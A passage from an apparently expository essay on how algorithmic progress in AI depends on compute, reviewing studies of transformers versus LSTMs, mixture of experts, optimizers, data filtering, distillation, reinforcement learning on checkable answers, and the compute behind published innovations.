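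Two checks support the result. LSTMs with two layers did worse than those with one at every size, so using a single layer does not explain the LSTM's weaker performance. The transformer's exponent also agrees with the range of 0.092 to 0.106 found in an independent study on similar data. The claim that the gain grows is therefore fairly well supported, at least between 10^15 and 10^17 FLOP, but the figure of 352 is much less so. Training a series of LSTMs with up to 10^20 FLOP would test the slope over three more orders of magnitude, at trivial cost to a large developer.

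### Progress measured from different starting points

When gains depend on scale, the yearly rate of algorithmic progress depends on the reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same kind of model every year, a modern mixture-of-experts transformer, and increases the compute at the historical rate of about 4.2-fold a year. The efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs improves by 63% a year, but relative to ordinary transformers it stays constant at a factor of two.

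Both measurements are correct. The first measures how much compute an LSTM would need to keep up, which is of little use to anyone deciding what to do next. A forecast based on it can keep coming true even if developers never improve on the methods they already use. Yearly rates such as those of Ho and colleagues come from models that span many years and levels of compute, so they probably include some of this effect.

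Forethought used figures from the first version of the study to estimate the size of this effect. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency relative to the LSTM rose 21,400-fold along the path that compute actually took. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, it would have risen 155-fold. Holding compute fixed lengthens the doubling time from about 7 months to about 13. Almost all of that slower progress came from the switch to transformers, so a developer who had already switched and stayed at 10^18 FLOP would have seen very little progress.

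Gundlach and colleagues suggest that growing compute, more than a steady flow of new ideas, may explain most algorithmic progress. But a gain of 352 requires both the transformer and 10^22 FLOP. A developer with that much compute and only LSTMs would not have had it, so there is no way to calculate how much of the gain came from each. The results do weaken projections that extend the yearly rate of algorithmic progress to a future in which compute stops growing.

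### An earlier classification

In May 2025, six months before the first version of the LSTM study, Sanderson and colleagues had already sorted seven innovations into compute-dependent and compute-independent ones and estimated the gain of each from published results. They classed the transformer (20 to 50), mixture of experts (7 to 11) and sparse attention (4.8 to 7) as compute-dependent, and rotary position encoding and layer normalisation (about 1.7 each) as compute-independent. The biggest gains were in the dependent group, which matches the later findings. Many of the estimates are rough. The 11 for mixture of experts, for instance, comes from comparing the chip-hours of two commercial models from different companies, which used different chips and differed in other algorithms as well.

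Their experiments used scaled-down versions of GPT-2 in two sizes, and training ran for 50,000 steps in each case:

| Change | Group | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalisation | independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
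| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention | independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

In sparse attention, each token attends to only some of the earlier tokens. Multi-query attention shares part of the attention calculation to save memory when the model runs. FlashAttention rearranges the calculation to suit the chip, which saves time without reducing the number of FLOP.

Sanderson and colleagues take the results as confirmation of their scheme, because the compute-dependent changes improved with size and the compute-independent ones helped at both sizes. But the combined gain from the independent changes fell by almost half when the model slightly more than doubled in size, although by their own definition a compute-independent algorithm should give similar gains at both levels of compute. The two sizes are probably too close together to show a trend. If the decline continued at that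 pace, the gain would disappear in a model of a few hundred million parameters, which seems unlikely given how widely large models use these components. The runs also stopped very early, since full training of a model like this takes about 600,000 steps.

The published gain for sparse attention in the larger model, 0.96, is inconsistent with the reported losses. Sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418, against 3.542 for the unmodified network, so it must have matched the unmodified network's final loss before the end of training, and its gain should be above 1. Multi-query attention has the same inconsistency, by a much smaller margin. Sparse attention may already have been useful at 110 million parameters.

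### Mixture of experts

The claim that a developer can scale up for years without any progress over ordinary transformers assumes that mixture of experts gives the same gain at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues put that gain at no more than a factor of 2, based on older comparisons. Studies that measured how the gain changes with scale have found much larger gains.

Tian, Chen and colleagues at the Chinese company Ant Group trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters for *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025). They fitted separate rules for the learning rate and batch size of ordinary and mixture-of-experts models, so that each kind had suitable settings. The gain from mixture-of-experts models grew as a power law both as the fraction of experts active for each token fell and as training compute rose. For a design with 3.1% of the experts active, they predicted a gain of more than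 7 at 10^22 FLOP. They then trained a model of this design, with 17.5 billion parameters of which 0.85 billion are active for each token, and an ordinary model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower loss with about a seventh of the compute.

This is good evidence for the size of the gain at one scale. The gain's growth with compute is less certain, because confirming the slope would take a second pair of models at a very different scale.

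In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) had found even larger gains. They made the experts smaller and more numerous than usual and optimised their size. From more than 100 training runs with models of up to 3.7 billion parameters, they estimated a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP and a gain of more than 40-fold beyond 10^25. The larger estimate deserves little weight, because their fit puts the irreducible loss at 0.47, where other studies of web text find values between about 1.7 and 2.0, and an error there would distort the curves most at large scale. Even at face value, a hundred-thousandfold increase in compute only doubles the gain, so most of the benefit is already present at 10^20 FLOP.

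Two studies from 2022 had found the opposite trend, with the advantage of mixture of experts narrowing or even reversing in larger models. Krajewski and colleagues trace this to choices in the earlier work, such as training models of every size on the same amount of data, which left the larger ones with too little, and never varying the size of the experts. When they varied both, the gain grew with scale. Whether a gain rises or falls with scale can thus depend on how researchers scale everything else. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) approaches the question of when to expect growth through theory, examining when adding experts mainly changes the constant in the scaling law and leaves the exponent alone.

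Forethought uses the estimates of 7 and 20 to argue that the LSTM study understates scale-dependence. If mixture of experts had a gain of 7 in 2023 instead of 2, the total would rise from 3,360 to nearly 12,000, and the scale-dependent share from 88% to 97%. Gundlach and colleagues now grant that the newer designs might be scale-dependent, but reply that these fall outside the period they studied. That is a fair defence of the 3,360, but it doesn't justify applying the flat factor of 2 to the models of 2026.

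### Optimizers

Some gains seem to shrink as compute grows. AdamW has been the standard optimizer for years, and inventors of alternatives have often reported that theirs train a model twice as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models from 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, tuning each optimizer with unusual care. It found that much of the reported advantage came from comparing new optimizers with a badly tuned AdamW. In one widely copied recipe, correcting the learning rate alone doubled AdamW's speed.

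The best alternatives, such as Muon and Soap, adjust whole matrices of parameters together, while AdamW adjusts each parameter separately. Their gain over AdamW was up to 1.4-fold in the smallest models but only 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion parameters. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. But the gain increased when Wen and colleagues trained a model of a given size on more data, so the effect of extra compute depended on whether it went into more data or more parameters.

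Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, dispute the decline. Tuning a large model as thoroughly as a small one would take too much compute, so researchers carry settings over from small models, using a rule that should differ between optimizers. Qiu and colleagues worked out how each optimizer's learning rate should change with the network's width and depth, and found that another setting, weight decay, should be inversely proportional to width. With these rules, Muon, Soap and a third optimizer, Shampoo, kept a gain of about 1.4 from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but the gain quickly vanished as the models grew if the rules were wrong.

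Small errors in tuning matter this much because loss falls slowly with compute. With an exponent of 0.05, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a 40% difference in compute, which is the entire gain in dispute. Wen and colleagues tuned their optimizers on models of up to about 500 million parameters and extrapolated the settings to 1.2 billion. For AdamW, they checked the extrapolated settings with a full search and found them close to the best. If the extrapolation was less accurate for Muon, its gain would seem to shrink at 1.2 billion parameters even if it didn't.

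Since Qiu and colleagues produced both patterns in one set-up by changing only the rule, the shrinking gain looks more like a tuning problem than a property of the optimizers. But neither study tested models larger than 1.4 billion parameters. Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, was trained with a variant of Muon, which suggests that its developers expected a benefit at that size but isn't a measurement of one. Poor tuning can also make a new method's gain seem to grow, if the old method's tuning gets worse with size, as may have happened with the LSTM.

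### Models that grow during training

*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful test so far of whether an architecture's gain grows with compute. Its main method starts by training a fairly shallow transformer, then, between halfway and four-fifths of the way through training, copies the middle layers, stacks the copies on top of the originals and continues training the deeper network. Chen and colleagues suspect that a network can't use its full depth early in training and that this waste gets worse as networks get deeper, which would explain why the gain grows.

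They tuned every architecture separately and trained each with several amounts of compute between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP. Over this range, the growing model's gain over an ordinary transformer rose from 1.30 to 1.55. A much simpler change, which renormalises the signal between groups of layers and adds back the output of the first group, produced a gain that rose from 1.12 to 1.25 without growing the model. Making an ordinary transformer deeper gave a constant gain of 1.08. When they trained the model with the simpler change using the ordinary transformer's settings, its gain no longer rose with compute, so a study that hadn't tuned each architecture separately would have missed the increase.

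They also tested the extrapolation on a second dataset, where the gain at 10^20 FLOP was 1.6. They trained a growing model with 7.4 billion parameters using 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, eight times the compute of the largest run used in their fits, and its loss was slightly lower than predicted. The estimated gain is 1.8 at that compute and 2.7 at 10^25 FLOP. Both estimates rely on extending the curve for ordinary transformers, which they had trained only up to about 10^20 FLOP, and the second is a projection over another four orders of magnitude. They report that the 7.4-billion-parameter model matched a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with about a twentieth of the compute, but they call that comparison indicative because the two models were trained on different data.

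These results contradict a common view among researchers that architectural changes affect only the constant in a scaling law. Chen and colleagues still think that constant gains are more common than growing ones, and the growth they found is slow. Between 10^20 and 10^25 FLOP, their gain rises by a factor of 1.7, and the mixture-of-experts gain of Krajewski and colleagues roughly doubles. Over the same range, the extended curves of Gundlach and colleagues show the transformer's gain over the LSTM growing by a factor of almost 90. If that slope is real, it is far steeper than any other that researchers have measured since 2017.

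## Gains from data, distillation and reasoning training

Architecture is only one part of the software behind a model. GPT-2 and the open Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly six years apart. Ho thinks tenfold yearly progress is most likely, which would make the newer model about a million times as efficient. In a review for Epoch AI, Ho calls that hard to believe for two networks with such similar designs. Over those years developers also improved their training data, learned to copy abilities from strong models into weaker ones, and began training models to reason. These gains need not grow with compute as the transformer's did, and one of them appears to shrink as compute grows.

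### Better data or better models

The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Developers used to train on barely sorted web pages. They now process the text heavily, and much of it is synthetic, generated by other models to suit the tasks developers care about. They also spend billions of dollars a year on data. Surge AI, which supplies human-made training data, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025, according to Epoch AI.

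Millidge points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 models perform far better than Meta's older Llama 2, despite having almost the same architecture and training set-up. This suggests that better data may explain the gap, but Qwen3 was also trained on much more text, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of data quality from that of quantity. Millidge offers no measurements, but suggests that training old and new designs on both old and new data with the same compute would be a cleaner test.

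In September 2026, two researchers published an experiment of that kind. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one public training recipe (the architecture, optimizer and settings) and one public dataset. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked by Reddit users, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. They trained models on combinations of recipe and dataset with between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data gave a 12.0-fold gain and six years of better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, data contributed about two-thirds of the combined gain.

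The two gains do not multiply, however. Their product is 44, but switching from the 2019 recipe and data to those of 2025 gave a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. With the 2025 data already in use, the 2025 recipe added only about another 25%. The experimenters describe the gains as mostly independent because adding one effect for the recipe and another for the dataset explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But that result applies to scores at a single amount of compute. Compute-equivalent gains multiply only if each extra point of score always requires the same multiple of compute, and here it evidently doesn't.

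The experimenters also warn against concluding that model research hardly mattered. They think its main contribution was making larger runs possible. As networks and clusters grow, training becomes unstable, memory runs out and some chips sit idle while others finish. Small runs that don't have these problems gain nothing from the fixes.

The gain from data could also shrink or grow with scale. A small network has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large one has capacity to spare, so careful selection should matter less as models grow. But OpenWebText has only about 9 billion tokens. That is plenty for a run of 10^19 FLOP, but a run of 10^21 FLOP with 20 tokens per parameter needs about 58 billion, so it would have to go through the dataset about six times. At that scale, the newer datasets would help simply because they are bigger.

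How much data matters also depends on how progress is measured. Ho and colleagues measured it by loss on standard texts. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that better training data does little for loss on a fixed collection of text, though it can raise benchmark scores a lot. If he is right, Millidge's explanation accounts for gains on benchmarks but not for most of the older, loss-based estimates.

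### Matching GPT-2 for $73

Training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, trained a model that beat GPT-2's average score on 22 benchmarks for about $73, using eight H100 chips for three hours. The cost had fallen about 600-fold in seven years. He used code from *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025), a small open-source project for training language models. *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (Karpathy, 2026) attributes the saving to better hardware, software, algorithms and data but doesn't divide it among them.

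Byrnes proposes a division:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | An Epoch AI estimate that FLOP per dollar rise 30% a year |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | Byrnes's guess |
| Better use of the chips | 2.5 | Byrnes's guess |
| Better data | 8 | Byrnes's guess |

Only the first factor comes from a published figure (1.3^7 is about 6.3). The other three are guesses, and multiplying all four gives 600. Byrnes, who says he has no experience training language models, offers the table as a check that the story is plausible. It shows only that data could have been the largest contributor.

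The project's later records are better evidence, since each came from a known change. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, lower-precision arithmetic and larger batches cut the training time from 3.04 to 2.76 hours in February 2026. In March, switching to NVIDIA's ClimbMix dataset cut it to 2.02 hours, a bigger saving than the two earlier changes together. Karpathy had already tried several other datasets, and all of them had made the results worse. Further improvements that month cut the time to 1.80 hours. At the same hourly price, that run costs about $43, a thousandth of what GPT-2 cost.

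Gains from using the chips more efficiently can't continue for long. The January run used 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP, which implies that it ran at about half the peak speed of eight H100s, so perfect software could have made it at most twice as fast at the same precision. A commenter on Byrnes's post gathered figures showing that large training runs reached 30% of peak speed in 2019 and between 38% and 55% since 2022. That is less than a twofold improvement, so Byrnes's figure of 2.5 looks slightly high, although nobody has published the percentage for GPT-2 itself.

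Byrnes's breakdown is hard to reconcile with the 700-fold fall in training compute that Cunningham and colleagues give for GPT-2. Only better algorithms and better data reduce the number of FLOP, and in Byrnes's table together they give a 40-fold reduction. Cunningham and colleagues matched GPT-2's loss, while Karpathy matched its benchmark scores. But if Byrnes is right that data does more for benchmarks than for loss, the compute needed to match the loss should have fallen more slowly than the compute needed to match the scores.

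### Filtering helps less as compute grows

Most large text datasets start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and developers usually filter out most of it. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether they should. They drew a random sample of about 670 million tokens from the archive and made five filtered versions of the sample, which kept between 2% and 50% of the text. They then trained models of different sizes on each version, using the number of passes through the data that gave the best result.

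The smallest models did better on filtered text, but models with 330 million parameters or more did better on the unfiltered sample than on any of the five filtered datasets once they had trained for long enough. A filtered dataset is small, so a model trained with a lot of compute repeats it many times and learns less on each pass, while the discarded pages still contain something new. The 330-million-parameter model even reached a lower loss when Mohri and colleagues added documents with their words in random order. They suggest that a large enough network can process bad text in separate components, where it does not interfere with the good text.

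Filtering therefore has a gain above 1 at low compute and below 1 at high compute, and the crossing point depends on the amount of text. For a model with a billion parameters, unfiltered text became better after about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, three passes through a sample of 2 billion tokens, and roughly ten through one of 10 billion. Extending this to a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl, Mohri and colleagues predict a crossing near 10^30 FLOP, about 2,000 times the 5 × 10^26 FLOP they give for the largest pretraining runs. That dataset is 24,000 times larger than any they tested, and the prediction covers only one of the five filters.

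Developers should therefore keep filtering for now, and Mohri and colleagues agree that it will matter as long as compute is the bottleneck. *TBDFiltering* (2026) describes a test under more ordinary conditions, in which Gemma 3 models of several sizes were trained from scratch on 172 billion tokens from three web datasets. Models trained on filtered text did significantly better on eight tasks than models trained on a random selection. The two results are compatible, because a developer who will use only a small part of the available text loses nothing by choosing the best part.

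Choosing data well therefore helps more at small compute budgets, whereas the transformer helped more at large ones. Developers can also improve data by adding new text, such as material they pay experts to write. Mohri and colleagues expect that synthetic text might raise the crossing point by increasing the supply of good tokens.

### Distillation

Good filters are often the product of other people's compute. The builders of FineWeb-Edu, the dataset behind nanochat's January record, used a language model to score web pages for quality. Karpathy's $73 does not include the cost of training that model. Distillation makes the same dependence much more direct:

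1. Somebody trains a strong model, called the teacher.
2. The developer of a smaller model, the student, has the teacher answer a large number of questions and records the answers. With access to the teacher's internals, the developer can also record the probabilities it gave to each possible next token.
3. The developer discards bad answers, such as solutions to maths problems that end in the wrong result.
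4. The student trains on what remains.

If the developer has only the teacher's text, the last step is ordinary training to predict the next token. With the probabilities, the student can learn to match the teacher's whole distribution. At each position the loss becomes

−Σ p(v) × ln q(v)

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens v, p(v) is the teacher's probability for v and q(v) is the student's. Suppose that at some point in a proof the teacher gives "so" a probability of 0.6, "hence" 0.3 and "thus" 0.1. Ordinary training shows the student whichever word the teacher happened to write and pushes it away from the other two. Matching the distribution teaches it that all three are acceptable and how common each one is, so it learns more from every token.

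According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's ability and took 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. That is a gain of about 33-fold for a developer who doesn't have to train the teacher. A developer who trains the teacher first uses 103% of the original compute and ends up with a slightly worse model, so the gain is below 1. The compute used to train a teacher can be spread over any number of students, but someone still has to train the teacher once.

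In *Limite 1B*, Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) trained a maths model with one billion parameters that solved 94% of the problems in the 2026 AIME competition. The model learned from 5.5 million solutions, about 26 billion tokens, and from a teacher model's 32 highest probabilities at each position. They put its training compute at 1.71 × 10^21 FLOP, about a fourteenth of what MobileLLM-R1, a model of similar size, needed to score 15.5 on an earlier AIME. The 6 × N × D rule gives about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP for Limite's pretraining alone, so the published figure cannot include the teacher's compute.

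To make the teacher, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VibeThinker-3B*, had trained one of Alibaba's three-billion-parameter Qwen models on reasoning that stronger models had written. Prignano and colleagues later used larger Qwen models to generate solutions in areas where Limite was still weak. Much of Limite's pretraining text was also synthetic. The final figure therefore greatly understates the compute behind the result.

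Limite's scores at different stages of training give a rough idea of how much it gained from distillation. Before post-training, the model solved 17% of the AIME 2026 problems when prompted to reason. After distillation it solved 82%, and everything that followed added 12 percentage points. Some of the increase from 17% to 82% came from allowing longer answers, since the early test cut the model off after 8,192 tokens and the later ones allowed more than 60,000.

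Researchers disagree about whether distillation is a one-off gain or a continuing one. Byrnes thinks it is the main reason the cost of running a model of a given quality has fallen about threefold a year. A commenter objected that once everybody distils, small models improve only as fast as large ones, so distillation itself adds no further gain. Byrnes replied that a 50-billion-parameter model distilled from a 2025 teacher should be better than one distilled from a 2024 teacher, so the size needed for a given quality keeps falling as long as the teachers improve. Both are right, because adopting distillation gives a one-off gain, and after that the students' progress depends on the compute and research that go into the teachers. Access to strong models can therefore spread capabilities, including dangerous ones, to people with little compute of their own.

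### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Distillation needs a teacher that can already do the task, whereas the reinforcement learning behind today's reasoning models needs only a way to check answers. In the basic procedure, which *ReSyn* (2026) sets out, the model writes several candidate solutions to a question. A program checks each solution, for example by comparing it with the known answer or by running tests on computer code, and gives it a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Training then makes the correct solutions more likely and the incorrect ones less likely, and the process repeats with new questions.

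A common version judges each attempt against the others in its group:

advantage = reward − average reward of the group

If two of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25. The two correct ones get an advantage of 0.75 and the other six get −0.25. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The same happens if all eight succeed. A group is useful only if it contains both kinds, and with a success rate of p this happens with probability 1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8:

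| Success rate before training | Share of groups that teach the model anything |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 99% |

At one success in a million attempts, only about one group in 125,000 is useful. For practical purposes the method doesn't work at all.

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) found the same cut-off in experiments. It tested four training methods on a task that the base model never solved. All four ended with a success rate of zero, including two that were designed to give credit for partial progress and were run for about five times as long. With all four methods, the model learned an easier version of the task, which the base model solved about 20% of the time.

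Reasoning training may fail even if the base model occasionally gets the right answer. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves mathematically that training can get stuck if the base model is poor. Faulty reasoning sometimes leads to the right answer by luck, and if this happens often enough compared with sound reasoning, the rewards strengthen the faulty reasoning.

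In some cases, reasoning training seems mainly to bring out abilities the base model already has. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning limited to 16 adjustable numbers raised a three-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 76.0% to 80.9% on grade-school maths problems and from 55.0% to 64.0% on a harder set. Sixteen numbers can't hold much mathematics, so the model must already have had most of what it needed.

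This is about as close as current training methods come to strict inertness, since the same algorithm greatly improves one base model and does nothing for another. But the threshold is a success rate on particular problems, and a developer can raise that rate with more pretraining compute, by choosing easier problems, or by distilling the model first. Both Xu and colleagues and Prignano and colleagues removed problems that their model always or never solved, and both distilled before reinforcement learning.

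Small models can also learn this way without distillation. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters learned to use a search tool on a single machine with four chips. Its rate of exactly correct answers rose from 9% to between 27% and 31% on average, and to 35% in the best run. Alibaba had already pretrained the model. Even for a leading model, reinforcement learning can add little to the total compute. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 100,000 chip-hours for it, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). Developers have since scaled this stage up quickly, and OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1.

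### Whether reasoning gains grow with scale

Some experiments suggest that larger models gain more from reinforcement learning. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) covers models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, with three runs of every configuration. With the same reinforcement learning compute, larger models generally did better. The advantage levelled off among the largest models. The 32-billion-parameter model was ahead of the 72-billion one at first, because a smaller model completes more training steps with the same compute. Larger models also take more compute to pretrain, so the comparison doesn't show which size a developer with a fixed total compute budget should choose. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best model size follows a predictable power law in training compute.

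The choice of method can also matter more at large scale. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute* found that different methods level off at different scores, no matter how long training continues. Suppose one method can never get beyond 60% and another can reach 70%. The second method's compute-equivalent gain is finite for scores below 60% and infinite for scores above it, because no amount of compute would get the first method past 60%. A developer whose runs stop well short of 60% might see no difference between the two methods.

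Small reasoning models are the main evidence on the other side. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025), the report on a predecessor of VibeThinker-3B with 1.5 billion parameters, presents it as a challenge to the belief that reasoning depends primarily on size. Prignano and colleagues have since put these models and much larger ones through the same two tests, taking the scores of the largest from a public leaderboard:

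| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 | Problems from research papers, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 70.9% | 18.1% |
| Limite | 1 billion | 94.0% | 25.1% |
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 93.9% | 29.8% |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 89.2% | 35.8% |
| GLM 5.2 | 753 billion | 99.2% | 56.7% |

Model size now explains very little of the difference in performance on competition maths. Limite is smaller than VibeThinker-1.5B, which came out less than a year earlier, but does far better. The improvement must come from data and training methods, including better teacher models. Size explains more on the research problems in the last column, where GLM 5.2 solves about twice as many as either of the best small models.

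Xu and colleagues propose that reasoning with checkable answers compresses into few parameters because it reuses the same operations, such as searching, testing constraints and correcting errors, while knowledge needs a large model because every fact takes up space. This would explain part of the pattern. VibeThinker-3B fits it, matching models hundreds of times its size on AIME but trailing them on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. But the small models are still far behind on the research problems, whose answers a program can also check, so checkable answers are evidently not enough for a small model to catch up. Those problems may draw on more knowledge of the mathematical literature, which Prignano and colleagues list among Limite's weaknesses.

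## Whether good algorithms can be found with little compute

Developers use compute for research as well as for training. Researchers try ideas on small models, rerun them with other settings, and drop most of them. According to the discovery claim, this takes so much compute that only the largest companies can find good algorithms. Researchers may have found a method on a few chips and only later run it on thousands, so a gain that grows with compute doesn't show that the method took much compute to find.

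### The compute behind 36 innovations

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, along with their predecessors. The result is a catalogue of 36 pretraining innovations that the developers actually used, from new architectures to ways of spreading training over many chips. For each one, Barnett went back to the original paper and added up the FLOP of every model trained for it, including those trained only for comparison. A few examples show the range:

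| Innovation | Year | FLOP used in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting text into tokens | 2015 | 9.0 × 10^18 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 |
| Rotary position encoding | 2021 | 9.6 × 10^19 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 |
| Chinchilla scaling law | 2022 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeek's version of mixture of experts | 2024 | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| Predicting several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 |

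A single H100 at peak speed could run all the experiments in the transformer paper in about eleven hours. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer brought by far the largest gain of any change between 2012 and 2023, so the most valuable change was also among those that needed the least compute. The Chinchilla study used about 2,600 times as much compute. It examined how models behave as they grow, and smaller experiments had already led the Kaplan team to the wrong answer.

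Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of FLOP. Eight of these are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so developers can check that the result is as good without training a whole model. They can still need a lot of hardware for a short time. One method for dividing a model among chips was tested on a cluster about as fast as 480 H100s.

Among the other 27, compute per innovation rose 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the speed of the hardware rose 2.14-fold. The computation chips provided per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more.

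Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a limit on compute. About half used no more compute than training GPT-2 did, and about half ran on hardware no faster than eight H100s. Barnett concluded that caps on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

That half consists mostly of older work. Eight of the ten innovations from before 2020 fall within a limit of 2 × 10^21 FLOP, close to GPT-2's training compute, but none of the eight from 2024 do. If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation that uses non-negligible compute will take 10^24 FLOP, and the median hardware will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s.

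These figures show how much compute researchers used, which may be much more than they needed. Several of the 2024 innovations came from DeepSeek and Meta, which had many chips, and one entry is only DeepSeek's confirmation of a training method that OpenAI researchers had published in 2022. Researchers with less compute would run smaller experiments and stop the unpromising ones earlier.

However, Barnett calls the totals a lower bound on the compute used, because the catalogue includes only published successes and leaves out a lot of other work. It omits failed experiments, most of the later work that confirmed an idea in larger models, the earlier research that each paper built on, everything closed companies kept private, and all of post-training. The catalogue also counts every innovation equally, whatever its gain, so half of the innovations could account for much more or much less than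 half of the progress.

### Did the largest advances need large experiments?

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that the changes behind the largest algorithmic gains needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. The post draws on the study by Sanderson and colleagues, which Josephson co-wrote. In that study, the largest gains came from compute-dependent changes such as the transformer and mixture of experts. Josephson guesses that such changes account for about 99% of the cumulative gain. They can appear useless or even harmful in small models, so a group with little compute might discard them.

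Critics quickly pointed out that the history is wrong. The experiments that introduced the transformer, the modern form of mixture of experts and multi-query attention each used only about 10^19 FLOP. The transformer's advantage was obvious at that scale. The smaller of the two models in the 2017 transformer paper took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to train and translated at least as well as an earlier system that had taken 7.7 × 10^19. Sanderson and colleagues concede in their paper that researchers may often first identify compute-dependent innovations in small experiments.

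But three famous successes are a biased sample, as one of the critics also noted. Large single advances are the easiest to spot, so people probably find them earlier and at smaller scale than other advances.

Multi-query attention, Josephson's main example, is a particularly poor one. While a model generates text, it stores numbers called keys and values for every earlier token. Attention has many parallel units, called heads, which ordinarily each keep their own keys and values. Multi-query attention makes all the heads share one set, so the model stores less. Sanderson and colleagues judged the method by its effect on training loss.

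The critics objected that this was the wrong benefit to measure. The method is meant to make a trained model more efficient to run, and the experiments didn't test that. It had worked at small scale from the start. Sanderson and colleagues themselves report that in the original 2019 experiments, the method cut the decoder's time per token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds, with hardly any change in translation quality.

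A researcher can also calculate how much memory a large model would save without training one, and only the effect on quality needs an experiment. Suppose a model has 96 layers with 96 heads each, and each head stores 128 numbers for the key and 128 for the value. The model then stores 2 × 96 × 96 × 128, or about 2.4 million, numbers per token. At two bytes each, the keys and values for a text of 10,000 tokens take up 47 gigabytes. If the heads in each layer share their keys and values, they take up half a gigabyte.

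### Extrapolating from small runs

Josephson's post also responds to an argument that Tom Davidson had made a month earlier, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Davidson thinks researchers may be able to extrapolate from experiments that use smaller and smaller fractions of a company's compute. If an experiment counts as "near-frontier" when it uses 1% as much compute as the largest training run, then the number of these experiments a company can afford is

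100 × total compute ÷ compute of the largest run

Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past decade. Davidson argues that if these experiments had been a bottleneck, algorithmic progress would have slowed, and it hasn't.

The second half of this argument is weaker than the first, because the yearly rates also count gains from scaling up existing methods. The discovery of new methods could have slowed without a visible drop in the rates.

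Josephson calls Davidson's point fair but replies that the meaning of "small" has changed. A small experiment at a leading company may now run on dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is more than most independent researchers can get. Barnett's data give some support to both. Compute per innovation grew 2.53-fold a year, so experiments became much larger. But the training compute of notable models grew about 4.3-fold a year, according to Our World in Data. Relative to those models, published experiments shrank by about 40% a year, or 14-fold over five years.

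Companies extrapolate from small training runs. OpenAI reported that it had predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. But predicting how one design will scale is easier than predicting which of two designs will perform better at large scale, since a small error in either prediction can reverse their order.

### Sutskever on how few chips it took

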